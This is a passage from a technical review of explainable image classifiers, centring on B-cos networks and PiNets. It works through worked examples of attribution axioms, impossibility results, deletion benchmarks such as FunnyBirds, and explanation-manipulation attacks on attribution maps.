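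The other PiNets had a decoder that mirrors the encoder and consists of transposed convolutions, which enlarge a feature map by spreading each value over a small patch with a learned filter. Nearby features therefore produce nearby coefficients, and the filters are the same everywhere in the image. These networks detected triangles far better than the naive variant. Lobet and Chiaromonte write that a network with such a decoder can only be accurate if its coefficients form meaningful detections. This seems too strong, since the quality of the maps varied considerably between training runs of the default PiNet.

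Before any tuning, the maps of these PiNets also scored higher than Grad-CAM's. The comparison changes once a threshold turns each map into a yes-or-no mask. Lobet and Chiaromonte chose the best threshold for each method on the test images, which requires knowing the right answers. After this step, the default PiNet did slightly worse than Grad-CAM. They tried three ways to improve it:

- Recursive feedback adds a penalty to the loss when the map from the second run, on the masked image, differs from the first.
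- Ensembling averages ten PiNets. An average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the ensemble still has a single map.
- Strong supervision gives the network the correct map for 25 of the 800 training images and penalises deviations from it.

Feedback and ensembling raised the PiNets to the level of Grad-CAM, and the 25 annotated maps brought the detection score close to perfect. All three techniques also made the maps less sensitive to the choice of threshold, which matters when there is no ground truth for tuning it. Grad-CAM reached a detection score of at least 0.9 only within a comparatively narrow range of thresholds.

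In the second-run test, accuracy dropped most for the naive variant, less for the networks with feedback, and least for the ensembles, whose drops were also the most consistent. The ensembles' result is more impressive than that of the feedback networks, because the feedback penalty trains the network on something close to the test itself.

PiNets should take more computation to train than ordinary classifiers, because the decoder adds about as many layers as the encoder has. Feedback requires a second pass through both, and an ensemble requires training ten networks.

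Strong supervision gives the best maps but makes them weaker evidence of how the network decides. A network trained to highlight what an annotator marked may do so while basing its decision on something else. Lobet and Chiaromonte warn that whoever supervises the explanations could bias them. This is probably not a problem on ToyShapes, where only a triangle reveals the class, but photographs often contain other clues, such as a litter box in a picture of a cat.

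### Mapping floods without pixel labels

In a second experiment, Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a PiNet on satellite images of floods. Flood-mapping models usually learn from images in which someone has marked every flooded pixel by hand. The PiNet's only labels for each image were the counts of pixels with water, without water and without valid data. For each pixel, its decoder outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, and the predicted water area is the sum of the water probabilities over all pixels.

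They compared it with a segmentation network trained on the hand-marked pixels. The two networks had the same architecture apart from the final sum. Both used a frozen encoder pretrained on satellite data, so training changed only the decoders.

The score is the overlap between predicted and actual water, divided by the total area that either of them covers. The PiNet reached 0.256 and the segmentation network 0.332. Lobet and Chiaromonte describe the PiNet as approaching the sharpness of models trained on pixel labels, which is generous because its score is only about three quarters of the segmentation network's, itself rather low. Still, the result is not trivial. If water covers a tenth of an image, a map that assigns a probability of 0.1 to every pixel predicts the area perfectly but scores only 0.05. The counts alone don't specify where the water is, so that information must have come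 from the architecture and the pretrained encoder.

Water area suits the design unusually well because it is a sum over pixels. The network has more freedom in how it divides up a score for whether an image shows a cat, because that is not a sum in the same sense.

### Does the linear form have to come last?

Lobet and Chiaromonte define alignment to require interpretable features, coefficients that come from the model itself, and "immediate precedence", which means that the coefficients construct the prediction directly through a simple operation. They argue that B-cos networks lack immediate precedence because they compute the output layer by layer, and the linear form W(x)x appears only after someone collapses the layers into one matrix. A PiNet computes its coefficients first and then uses them in a weighted sum to produce the prediction.

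The description of B-cos networks is accurate but less damaging than it sounds, because collapsing the layers only changes the order of multiplication. The network applies the layers' matrices to the input one after another, while the explanation comes from multiplying the same matrices together first, so both are exact. Lobet and Chiaromonte worry about attribution scores that go through complex transformations before they form a prediction, but the contributions in a B-cos map add up directly to the logit.

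The order of computation still matters in practice. PiNet coefficients are ordinary outputs, so a designer can train them towards annotated maps without the extra passes that the CoDA networks needed to penalise W(x). But the weighted sum in a PiNet covers only the final step. The encoder and decoder are ordinary networks, and explaining why a pixel got a coefficient of 0.9 requires a separate method. In a B-cos network, the same matrix product also explains neurons in the intermediate layers, although it does not account for how the input set the cosine factors.

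Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, also describe B-cos networks as collapsing to an input-dependent linear transform, and propose a simpler convolutional network. (They use "alignment" in a different sense, to mean keeping features in the same order from layer to layer.) The last layer reserves a fixed group of feature maps for each class, and the raw class score is the average of all the values in that group. If there are two classes with averages of 3 and 1, the network divides each by their sum and outputs 0.75 and 0.25.

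Farvardin and Chapman prove that averaging a class's feature maps gives exactly the Grad-CAM map for that class, so the explanation requires no extra computation. The maps come right before the prediction, much like the coefficients of a PiNet with a soft second look. But each value summarises a region of the image, and the maps do not divide the score among pixels. The maps did well in a pixel-removal test, though not as well as slower methods that repeatedly cover parts of the image.

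The strongest evidence against requiring immediate precedence comes from Lobet and Chiaromonte's own experiment. The PiNet with the naive decoder satisfies it, yet its maps located triangles no better than chance. B-cos networks don't satisfy it, but the maps of most convolutional ones did well in the grid pointing game. The two tests are too different to compare the scores directly, but in both cases the quality of the map depended on how the architecture and training constrained the weights. Lobet and Chiaromonte accept this for their own networks, since they list meaningfulness as a separate criterion. One output can have several complete maps, and with a PiNet we at least know which one the final sum used.

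## What an exact linear map does and does not guarantee

In a bias-free B-cos network, the input contributions given by the linear map sum exactly to the output, and the papers often treat this exactness as the main reason to trust the map. A unit with two inputs is enough to check how much exactness alone guarantees.

### The proof that contributions add up

If every layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which may depend on that input, and adds nothing, the product of these matrices is a single matrix that maps the network's input to the output. The contributions of the input's entries to any unit then add up to that unit's output. This holds for every input and for units at any depth, however each layer's matrix depends on its input, so it covers B-cos layers, ReLU, MaxOut, attention and bias-free normalisation. It also covers skip connections, which only add the identity to the layer's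 matrix. The proof breaks down when a layer adds something that does not come from the network's input, such as the positional embeddings of the B-cos vision transformers.

The backward pass that computes a unit's row has to treat the cosine factors, and any attention weights and standard deviations, as constants. Otherwise it returns the true gradient instead of that row.

Being dynamic linear is a very weak property by itself. Every function f that outputs zero for a zero input meets Groß and colleagues' definition, because the weights f(x)·x/‖x‖² reproduce f(x) at every nonzero x. A proof that a network is dynamic linear is therefore informative only for the particular matrices that its layers produce.

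### Three complete maps of one unit

A B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0) outputs 1.8 for the input (3, 4). This example follows from the unit's formula and is not taken from any paper.

| Map | Weights | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic linear map | (0.6, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| Gradient times input | (0.984, −0.288) | (2.952, −1.152) | 1.8 |
| Trivial map | (0.216, 0.288) | (0.648, 1.152) | 1.8 |

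The gradient of a B-cos unit is

B · |c|^(B−1) · ŵ − (B−1) · |c|^B · sgn(c) · x/‖x‖

where c is the cosine between input and weights and sgn(c) is its sign. The first term is the effect of a larger dot product. The second is the effect of a longer input, which lowers the cosine. With c = 0.6 the gradient is 1.2 · (1, 0) − 0.36 · (0.6, 0.8), so the second input has a negative weight. Raising it makes the input point further away from (1, 0).

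The gradient's contributions add up to 1.8 because doubling both inputs doubles the unit's output, and for any function that scales this way, the gradient contributions add up to the output. They don't for other layers. For example, doubling the inputs of a layer normalisation leaves its output unchanged, so its gradient contributions add up to zero. In the earlier example with inputs 8 and 2, the output before adding the constant β was 2, and the dynamic linear contributions, 8/3 and −2/3, do add up to 2.

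The trivial map uses the weights f(x)·x/‖x‖² and so divides the output in proportion to the squared inputs, 9 to 16. Its weights are perfectly aligned with the input, yet it contains no information about the model beyond the output. For an image classifier, it would give every class the same picture, apart from scale and sign. A map can therefore be complete and closely aligned with the image without being a good explanation. This one would do poorly in the grid pointing game, where a map that is the same for all classes scores at chance on average.

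For a single unit, the dynamic weights equal 1/B times the gradient plus (1 − 1/B) times the trivial weights, so at B = 2 they lie halfway between the two. Many other complete maps exist, because changing the weights by any vector perpendicular to x leaves the sum unchanged. Two inputs allow one independent direction of change. A 224 by 224 image in the six-channel encoding has 301,056 input values and therefore 301,055 such directions.

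The same ambiguity shows up in trained networks. Integrated Gradients is also complete for a bias-free network when it starts from an all-zero input, because the network outputs zero there. But on the convolutional B-cos networks of Böhle and colleagues, it localised far worse than W(x). Both attributions sum to the same logit, so completeness cannot explain why W(x) localises well.

### Deleting an input

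Setting the second input to zero raises the unit's output from 1.8 to 3, even though that input contributed 0. The output would not change if the weights stayed at (0.6, 0), but removing the second input raises the cosine from 0.6 to 1, which changes the weights to (1, 0). In a photograph, the second input might be clutter next to the feature that a filter responds to. The clutter weakens the filter's response, but the map is blank there, so a viewer could not tell that the response would be stronger without it.

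Deleting the first input lowers the output by 1.8, to zero, which matches the map. Deleting the second raises it by 1.2. No complete map could match both effects, because 1.8 and −1.2 add up to 0.6, while the entries of a complete map must add up to the output, 1.8. The gradient map is closer for the second input, at −1.152, but it gives 2.952 for the first, where the true effect is 1.8.

The mismatch arises when contributions, which divide up one output, are read as deletion effects, which compare outputs for different inputs. The two are equal for a fixed linear function without a constant, but they generally differ in a B-cos network because each input value also helps set the weights applied to the others.

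### Arguments for W(x)

Many maps are complete, but Böhle and colleagues prefer W(x) because it is the matrix the network effectively applies to the input. Their pseudocode for a B-cos layer supports this, since the layer computes the weight, here 0.6, before the output. To build the trivial map, one needs the output first and then divides it up. The same rule also produces W(x) for every input, so nobody can choose a flattering map after seeing the prediction.

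This is a good reason to prefer W(x) over an arbitrary complete map. We still have to choose what counts as a weight, because the computation also depends on the input's length of 5, and most of that length comes from the second input.

The other argument relies on alignment. A B-cos unit's weights are always ŵ multiplied by a factor of at most 1, so the unit can produce the trivial map only if ŵ points along the input. For a given input, a large output also requires a cosine close to 1. The ambiguity disappears as the cosine approaches 1, because the three maps differ only by vectors at right angles to x, and these shrink to zero. For the input (3, 4) and the weights (0.6, 0.8), all three maps give the contributions 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to the output of 5.

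The effects of deletion also agree better with the contributions in this case. Removing the first input lowers the output by 2.44, and removing the second lowers it by 3.92. The signs and order of these effects match those of the contributions, but both effects are larger because deletion also reduces the cosine. For a perfectly aligned unit, deleting inputs that supply a fraction s of the output leaves (1 − s)^((B+1)/2) of it. At B = 2, deleting inputs that supply 10% of the output lowers it by about 15%.

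So alignment pressure not only makes the pictures look nicer but also pushes units towards the regime in which a contribution is a usable guide to the effect of deletion. However, a perfectly aligned weight vector is a scaled copy of the input, so it cannot show what the unit ignores. A map becomes informative when the weights leave something out, such as the background, but in that case the three maps disagree again. The argument also covers only one unit at a time. *B-cos LM* found that trained networks still contain badly aligned units. One such unit changes the factors in all later layers.

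Without such restrictions on the weights, exactness is worth little, as the PiNet with the naive decoder showed.

### Do B-cos maps satisfy the attribution axioms?

Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, make a much stronger claim for B-cos explanations. Their image classifier computes a feature vector with a B-cos network and compares it with the vectors of a few training images from each class. They require a faithful explanation to satisfy six axioms from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017). They write that it was unclear whether B-cos networks meet these axioms, and offer a proof that they do.

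The proof assumes that W(x) is fixed. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that it varies from input to input, but argue that it stays constant while a single input is explained. This assumption is enough for completeness, which concerns one input. Most of the other axioms compare outputs across inputs, and for those the assumption removes the input dependence that makes a B-cos network different from linear regression. The table lists the axioms in Wolf and colleagues' wording, slightly shortened, with the result of checking each one on small B-cos networks.

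| Axiom | Requirement | B-cos maps |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Contributions add up to the output | Holds without biases |
| Linearity | The map of a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their maps | Holds if the network itself adds the two models' outputs |
| Sensitivity | An input gets a non-zero contribution if changing it alone changes the output | Fails |
| Implementation invariance | Models with equal outputs for all inputs get equal maps | Fails |
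| Dummy | An input on which the output never depends gets zero | Fails |
| Symmetry | Two inputs get equal contributions if swapping them never changes the output | Fails |

In this model, the contributions add up to the class score minus a fixed constant, so even completeness holds only up to that constant. One of the three tested networks is a vision transformer with pretrained weights. It probably uses the positional embeddings of Böhle and colleagues' transformers, in which case its maps also leave out what the embeddings contribute.

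The unit with weights (1, 0) violates sensitivity. Changing the second input from 4 to 0 changes the output from 1.8 to 3, but the second input's contribution is 0 both before and after. The proof assumes that the other inputs' contributions stay the same when one input changes, but here the first input's contribution rises from 1.8 to 3. Even with fixed weights, the proof would show only that the changed input has a non-zero contribution either before or after the change.

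For implementation invariance, Wolf and colleagues argue that if W1(x)x = W2(x)x for all x, then W1(x) = W2(x). This is true for constant matrices and false for matrices that depend on x. Two genuine B-cos networks can demonstrate it. The first is a single MaxOut neuron with B = 2 and the weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which computes x1²/‖x‖. The second has four MaxOut neurons with B = 4. Each of these also has a pair of opposite weight vectors, and the four pairs lie along (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A linear output unit adds up the neurons with the weights 5/6, −1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. A neuron whose unit-length weights are ŵ outputs (ŵᵀx)⁴/‖x‖³, and the weighted sum simplifies to

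(x1⁴ + x1²·x2²) / ‖x‖³ = x1² / ‖x‖

The two networks therefore agree for every input. At (3, 4), the four neurons output 0.648, 2.048, 4.802 and 0.002, and their weighted sum is again 1.8. But the contributions are (1.8, 0) in the first network and (1.224, 0.576) in the second, so the second network's map assigns about a third of the output to an input that contributes nothing in the first.

A third network that subtracts the second from the first outputs zero for every input. Its contributions at (3, 4) are 0.576 and −0.576, which violates the dummy axiom because the output depends on neither input. It also violates symmetry, because swapping the inputs never changes the output. The symmetry axiom as worded is too strict. Even the plain sum x1 + x2 fails it, because the inputs 3 and 4 contribute 3 and 4. But the third network violates symmetry even when the inputs are equal, with contributions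 of about 0.18 and −0.18 at (1, 1).

These hand-built networks show that the axioms are not general properties of B-cos explanations, but they do not show how far trained networks depart from the axioms. A B-cos network can still satisfy them in particular cases. If a single B-cos layer feeds a linear output and all its units have the same B, the function determines the map, because the relation between W(x), the gradient and the trivial map also holds for the weighted sum.

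It is debatable whether a failure of implementation invariance is a defect. The best argument for W(x) is that it describes the computation the network performed, and two networks that compute the same function in different ways might deserve different explanations. Anyone who makes this argument cannot also claim implementation invariance as a virtue. Someone who wants to understand a particular network may prefer W(x), but a map that depends on how the network computes a function is poorly suited to questions about the function alone, such as how a loan decision would change with income.

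### Impossibility results for complete attributions

Srinivas and Fleuret's result against complete maps did not apply to networks without biases. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a different result. They ask whether a user who sees only a feature's attribution can tell how the model behaves when that feature changes a little, for instance whether the output rises or falls.

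Suppose one single-input model outputs x, and another outputs 2x up to x = 2 and 6 − x beyond that. Both output 0 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 3, so a complete method that measures from 0 has to give the input an attribution of 3 in both models at x = 3. Near that point, however, the first model's output rises with x while the second's falls. The general proof similarly keeps the model's behaviour near the example and adjusts the model further away until the attribution takes any desired value.

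Bilodeau and colleagues state their result in terms of a test between two possible behaviours. Specificity is the chance that the user correctly accepts the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance that the user correctly detects the second, each in the worst case over the models. They prove that the two add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves with 0.5 on each, so the attribution does not help. This holds for every complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. SHAP averages the effect of adding an input over all orders in which the inputs could be added.

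The theorem does not cover dynamic linear maps as it stands, for three reasons:

- A method must be a function of the model's input-output behaviour, a baseline and the example. W(x) also depends on how the network computes its output, as the two networks above demonstrate.
- Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. The network that always outputs zero violates this.
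- The class of models must be rich enough to contain every behaviour in question, with straight pieces elsewhere. Doubling the input of a bias-free B-cos network without normalisation always doubles its output, so it cannot represent the model that rises until 2 and then falls.

The third reason is weaker for images than it looks. In the six-channel encoding, r and 1 − r always add up to 1, so a unit with B = 1 can add them to produce a constant that serves as a bias. Böhle and colleagues found trained networks doing something similar with the edges of images.

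W(x) does not meet the theorem's conditions, but the theorem's conclusion can still hold for it. This is easy to reproduce in small networks. The table shows three, built from units with the weights (1, 0).

| Network | Output at (3, 4) | W(x) at (3, 4) | Output at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit with B = 2 | 1.8 | (0.6, 0) | 3.0 |
| 0.6 times a unit with B = 1 | 1.8 | (0.6, 0) | 1.8 |
| 1.2 times a unit with B = 1, minus a unit with B = 2 | 1.8 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |

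At (3, 4) the three networks have the same output, weights and contributions. Yet deleting the second input raises the output of the first network by 1.2, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third by 1.2. A user with only the map cannot tell these cases apart, but a user with the true gradient can, since its entries for the second input are −0.288, 0 and 0.288. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. In a B-cos network, a user can compute both the map and the gradient, because the gradient takes the same backward pass as W(x) without holding the factors fixed.

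Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether such worst cases are rare in practice by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five with tables and three with small images. They used 20 test examples per network and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost all experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the feature mattered. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

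The experiments used ordinary ReLU and convolutional networks trained without alignment pressure, so they do not directly measure B-cos maps. The image tests also treated single pixels as features, whereas people read a contribution map by regions. A B-cos map may well be better at showing whether a region matters, but its completeness is no reason to expect this.

Changing the input and running the model again can show whether the output is sensitive to particular pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for ten pixels covered by a watermark. They assume that the model's output cannot change faster than its input, and look for an output change of more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such a sensitivity more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. This is the worst case, and a real watermark may need far fewer runs.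 A contribution map cannot replace this test, but it can suggest which ten pixels to change, as the weights of the watermark neuron did in the B-cos DenseNet.

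## Independent tests of the explanations

Nearly all the test results for B-cos image maps so far come from the people who designed the networks. The most useful outside evidence comes from a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, which tested B-cos classifiers on two benchmarks of its own. Both benchmarks remove part of an image, measure how much a class score falls, and check whether the explanation gave that part matching importance. The small units worked by hand above suggest that B-cos maps should do only moderately well on these benchmarks, because deleting one input also changes the weights on the others.

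### Deleting one patch of a photograph

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches, delete one patch at a time, and record how far the logit of the correct class drops. The score is the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch. It is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, suppose four patches contribute 5, 3, 1 and −1 to a logit, and deleting them one at a time lowers it by 4, 1, 2 and 0. Only the two middle patches swap places, so the correlation is 0.8.

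To prepare the models for images with missing patches, the researchers first fine-tune each one for 30 epochs on a set of images, half of which have one blank patch. They choose the patch at random, so its position carries no information about the class. The fine-tuning changes the models slightly. It moved a ResNet-50's probability for the correct class by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

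| Model | Explanation | Rank correlation | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Input × Gradient | 0.070 | 76.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 76.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 76.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.255 | 76.9% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Its own contribution map | 0.314 | 75.8% |
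| BagNet-33 | Its own map | 0.797 | 68.4% |

Hesse and colleagues found that the B-cos map outperformed all 19 post-hoc methods they tried on the ordinary ResNet-50, though the B-cos network was about one point less accurate. The map's wide lead over Input × Gradient supports the inventors' claim that the improvement comes from changing the network.

Still, 0.314 is a weak correlation, so the patches' contributions give only a rough idea of which deletion would hurt the prediction most.

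BagNet does far better because it computes evidence separately from small regions of 33 by 33 pixels and combines it linearly, so patches that lie far apart hardly affect each other's contributions. Deleting a patch therefore changes the output by nearly the amount of that patch's contribution. With this design, BagNet is 7.4 points less accurate than the B-cos network. Across the models tested, higher accuracy tended to go with a lower best score.

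The benchmark defines a patch's importance as the effect of deleting it alone. A method that deleted each patch and reported the resulting drop would therefore score exactly 1 on any network, whether or not its values added up to the logit. The researchers acknowledge that they treat patches as independent and never delete two together. If either of two wheels is enough for a network to recognise a car, deleting one may change little, even though the network used both.

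The patches are also coarse. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to tell apart, so the fine detail that makes B-cos maps attractive remains largely untested.

The B-cos network did worse than the ordinary one when each image was missing the single patch whose deletion did the most damage, a result the paper does not comment on. The fine-tuned ordinary ResNet-50 still classified 54.0% of images correctly, compared with 38.3% for the B-cos version. The B-cos network may rely more heavily on single regions, or it may have learned less from the fine-tuning, which raised its score on these images by 4 points, against 12 for the ordinary network.

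### How much the deletion method matters

When Hesse and colleagues ran the same comparison without fine-tuning, the unfamiliar images reversed the order of two popular methods. Grad-CAM led Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline by 0.342 to 0.261 without fine-tuning, while Integrated Gradients led by 0.255 to 0.236 after it.

The gap was much larger in a pixel-removal test, where Grad-CAM scored 0.537 and Integrated Gradients 0.198 with the uniform baseline. Results on such tests also depend on a model's overall confidence, which makes it hard to compare two models. Böhle and colleagues tested each B-cos transformer this way using only the 250 images it classified correctly with the most confidence. The Darmstadt group objects that these images may not be representative.

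Their own benchmark is less sensitive to such choices. Filling the holes with random values or a blurred image instead of zeros barely changed the ranking of methods, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96.

They also used it to test the effect of removing biases. Removing batch normalisation from an ordinary ResNet-50 improved the scores of all the methods they examined, and removing the remaining biases improved nearly all of them again. They describe the loss of accuracy as insignificant, but accuracy fell from 76.9% to 75.1% and then to 73.3%. The B-cos ResNet-50, which also has no biases, reaches 75.8%.

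### Birds with removable parts

The group's earlier benchmark avoids holes altogether. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and the renderer can leave out any of these parts. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is nothing new to the network. (The paper thanks Böhle and Schiele for feedback, but neither is an author.)

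The benchmark grades an explanation on three scales from 0 to 1:

- "Parts found" checks whether the parts that an explanation marks as important are enough to keep the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether irrelevant parts stay unmarked. The researchers call this completeness, but it has nothing to do with contributions adding up.
- "Ranking" compares the importance of each part with the drop in the logit when that part disappears. Here 0.5 means no relation and 1 means the same order.
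- "Right class" takes two wrong species that each share two different parts with the bird, and checks whether the explanation for each species favours its own two parts.

| Model and explanation | Accuracy | Parts found | Ranking | Right class | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Input × Gradient | 100% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 100% | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
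| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 100% | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, own map | 96% | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 99% | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| BagNet, own map | 100% | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Hesse and colleagues report that the B-cos network has a higher mean score than competing methods on the same architecture, but its lead over Integrated Gradients is 0.01, about what one might get from training the same model twice. Two runs of an ordinary ResNet-50 differed by up to 0.008, and two runs of a transformer by up to 0.039. The B-cos map is clearly better at ranking the parts, where its score corresponds to a correlation of 0.38 against 0.18, and clearly worse at separating classes. Replacing the ResNet-50 with an ordinary VGG-16 and using Grad-CAM helped more than switching to B-cos.

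The B-cos network was also less accurate, making about 20 errors on the 500 test images, while the ordinary ResNet-50 made almost none. In 13% of cases, removing a background object lowered the B-cos network's logit for the correct species by 5% or more, which almost never happened with the ResNet-50. The background objects give no information about the species, and the researchers found the result surprising. An accurate map of this network would have to assign some evidence to the background, which would lower its score on a localisation test.

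### The same features with a different last layer

*How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) is only partly independent, since Böhle and Schiele co-wrote it, but its results complicate their earlier comparisons. The team froze a pretrained network and trained only a small classifier, called a probe, on its features. They did this with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for B-cos networks, and with ordinary cross-entropy, the usual loss for other networks. The probes make up less than 10% of the parameters.

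The table gives grid pointing game scores for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with one row for each of three ways of pretraining without labels. The ordinary networks' explanations come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a post-hoc method that passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs.

| Pretraining | B-cos map, cross-entropy | B-cos map, binary cross-entropy | Ordinary network with LRP, cross-entropy | Ordinary network with LRP, binary cross-entropy |
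|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 48% | 81% | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 43% | 71% | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 43% | 80% | 52% | 92% |

Changing the loss used to train the last layer improved the B-cos maps by 28 to 37 points and the ordinary networks' maps by 18 to 40 points. With the right loss, an ordinary network explained by LRP localised about as well as a B-cos network, and better for DINO.

Some of the advantage that B-cos maps showed in older results may have come from the loss. Böhle and colleagues compared the maps with explanations of ordinary networks from a public library, and such networks are normally trained with cross-entropy. The loss cannot account for all of the advantage, because Input × Gradient improved consistently with the new loss only on B-cos networks.

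The cause is that different probe weights can give the same cross-entropy loss. Softmax computes probabilities from only the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, a probe might have two features, whose values for some image are 2 and 1. If the weights are (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B, the logits are 2 and 1. Adding (−1, 3) to both sets of weights gives (0, 3) for class A and (−1, 4) for class B, and the logits become 3 and 2. The probability of class A is still 73%, and the two probes give the same probabilities for every other image too. But the features' contributions to class A change from (2, 0) to (0, 3).

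Softmax cross-entropy gives the same loss to probes that differ only by a constant added to every class's score, so which one training finds depends partly on chance. Gairola and colleagues built two such probes for a real network and used LRP to explain the class "bighorn" with each. The resulting maps scored 65.7% and 11.9% in the grid pointing game. Binary cross-entropy does distinguish such probes, because it penalises a constant added to the wrong classes.

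For the B-cos networks that highlighted the edges of every image, Böhle and colleagues avoided this problem another way, by subtracting the average logit and its map from those of each class. This gives class A the contributions (1, −0.5) under either probe. The problem can affect a map of a single logit, but not a map of the difference between logits.

Changing the loss had little effect on accuracy. On three vision transformers, the probes with binary cross-entropy scored between 1.2 points lower and 0.4 points higher than the others. Larger probes also helped. On an ordinary DINO network, replacing the single layer with three B-cos layers raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the localisation score of Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89%. Using ordinary layers instead of B-cos layers consistently worsened localisation in the grid game. This is decent evidence that alignment pressure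 is useful even in a small part of a network.

### What localisation can show

A localisation score is evidence about a map only if the network uses the object, and the background result from the artificial birds shows that a network may not do so even when the background carries no information. The score is better at detecting bad maps than at confirming good ones. If a network classifies the tiles correctly but its map for "goldfinch" lies mostly on a car, something is wrong with the map or with the way the network handles the grid.

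Another weakness of the B-cos papers was their easy image grids. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) includes B-cos networks in a benchmark with harder combinations. One grid pairs Bernese mountain dogs with Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look much alike.

They also count negative contributions, which the grid pointing game ignores. Suppose a map puts 6 units of positive evidence on the target's tiles and 2 elsewhere, and 1 unit of negative evidence on the target's tiles and 5 elsewhere. The pointing game gives 6/8, or 0.75. Their accuracy score counts the negative evidence on the wrong tiles as correct and gives 11/14, or 0.79. This scoring suits methods that produce negative values, but it is not obvious that a good network should have evidence against a class on every other tile. Böhle and colleagues changed their training targets to stop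 B-cos networks from relying on such negative evidence.

Fresz and colleagues also check whether the ranking of methods is consistent across individual images, which most benchmarks do not. If it is not consistent, the average ranking is of little use for predicting the ranking on a new image.

Grids are unnecessary when someone has outlined the object by hand. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) uses 1,000 ImageNet photographs with such outlines to compare 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks, always explaining the class that the network predicted. Such a test would suit B-cos maps because it needs no unnatural tiling and is not limited to images that the network classifies with great confidence. It would still assume that the evidence lies inside the outline.

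### Do the maps help people?

The direct test is whether people who see the maps become better at predicting the model's behavior or noticing its mistakes. Two literature searches found no such study with B-cos image maps. *B-cos LM* does report human ratings, but of explanations for language models, not image classifiers.

*Sparks of Explainability* describes how such a study can work. Participants see images with a classifier's decisions, then try to predict its decisions themselves. During training, one group also sees explanations, another sees none, and a control group sees maps that highlight whatever stands out in the image, regardless of the classifier. In one task, the classifier separates two plant families by their leaves. The researchers picked families that leaf shape does not distinguish, so participants would have to learn from the veins and edges that the explanations highlight.

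People were worse at predicting the classifier's output when they saw the uninformative maps than when they saw no explanation. This is a reason to be careful with B-cos pictures, which look convincing. A good control for them would be the trivial map, which is a copy of the image regardless of what the network has learned.

Asking people to rate explanations is easier than testing whether the explanations are accurate, but it measures only which ones people prefer. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected about 633,000 ratings from 24 people on 20 explanation methods. The raters judged, for example, whether an explanation was easy to understand and whether it matched how they would explain the class themselves. They preferred highlighted images to lists of concepts, and tended to favour LIME and SHAP. But people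 can't see from a picture whether it describes the network correctly, so a map that highlights the bird when the network used the sky would probably get good ratings.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, found they could alter an ordinary network's explanation at will with barely visible changes to the image, while the output stayed about the same. They trace this to the geometry of the function the network computes. The literature searches found no such attack on B-cos image models, and the Darmstadt group did not include stability under small changes in its bird benchmark.

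Such an attack can work on a single B-cos neuron, for example a MaxOut neuron with B = 2 and the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the input (1.01, 1), MaxOut selects the first vector, and the output of 0.718 comes entirely from the first coordinate. For (1, 1.01), the output is again 0.718, but it comes entirely from the second coordinate. Most of the newer B-cos networks have no MaxOut, so their weights change continuously instead of jumping. They could still change quickly, and how quickly they do so in a trained network is an open question.

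*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone with control over a network can alter it to produce chosen explanations while all class probabilities stay the same on all the data. That work predates B-cos networks, but their exact maps do not protect them from such changes. The check of the attribution axioms produced a network of B-cos units that outputs zero for every input, yet has the contributions 0.576 and −0.576 at (3, 4). Adding ten copies of it to the unit with the weights (1, 0) leaves the output at (3, 4) unchanged at 1.8, but changes the contributions from (1.8, 0) to (7.56, −5.76), which still add up to 1.8.

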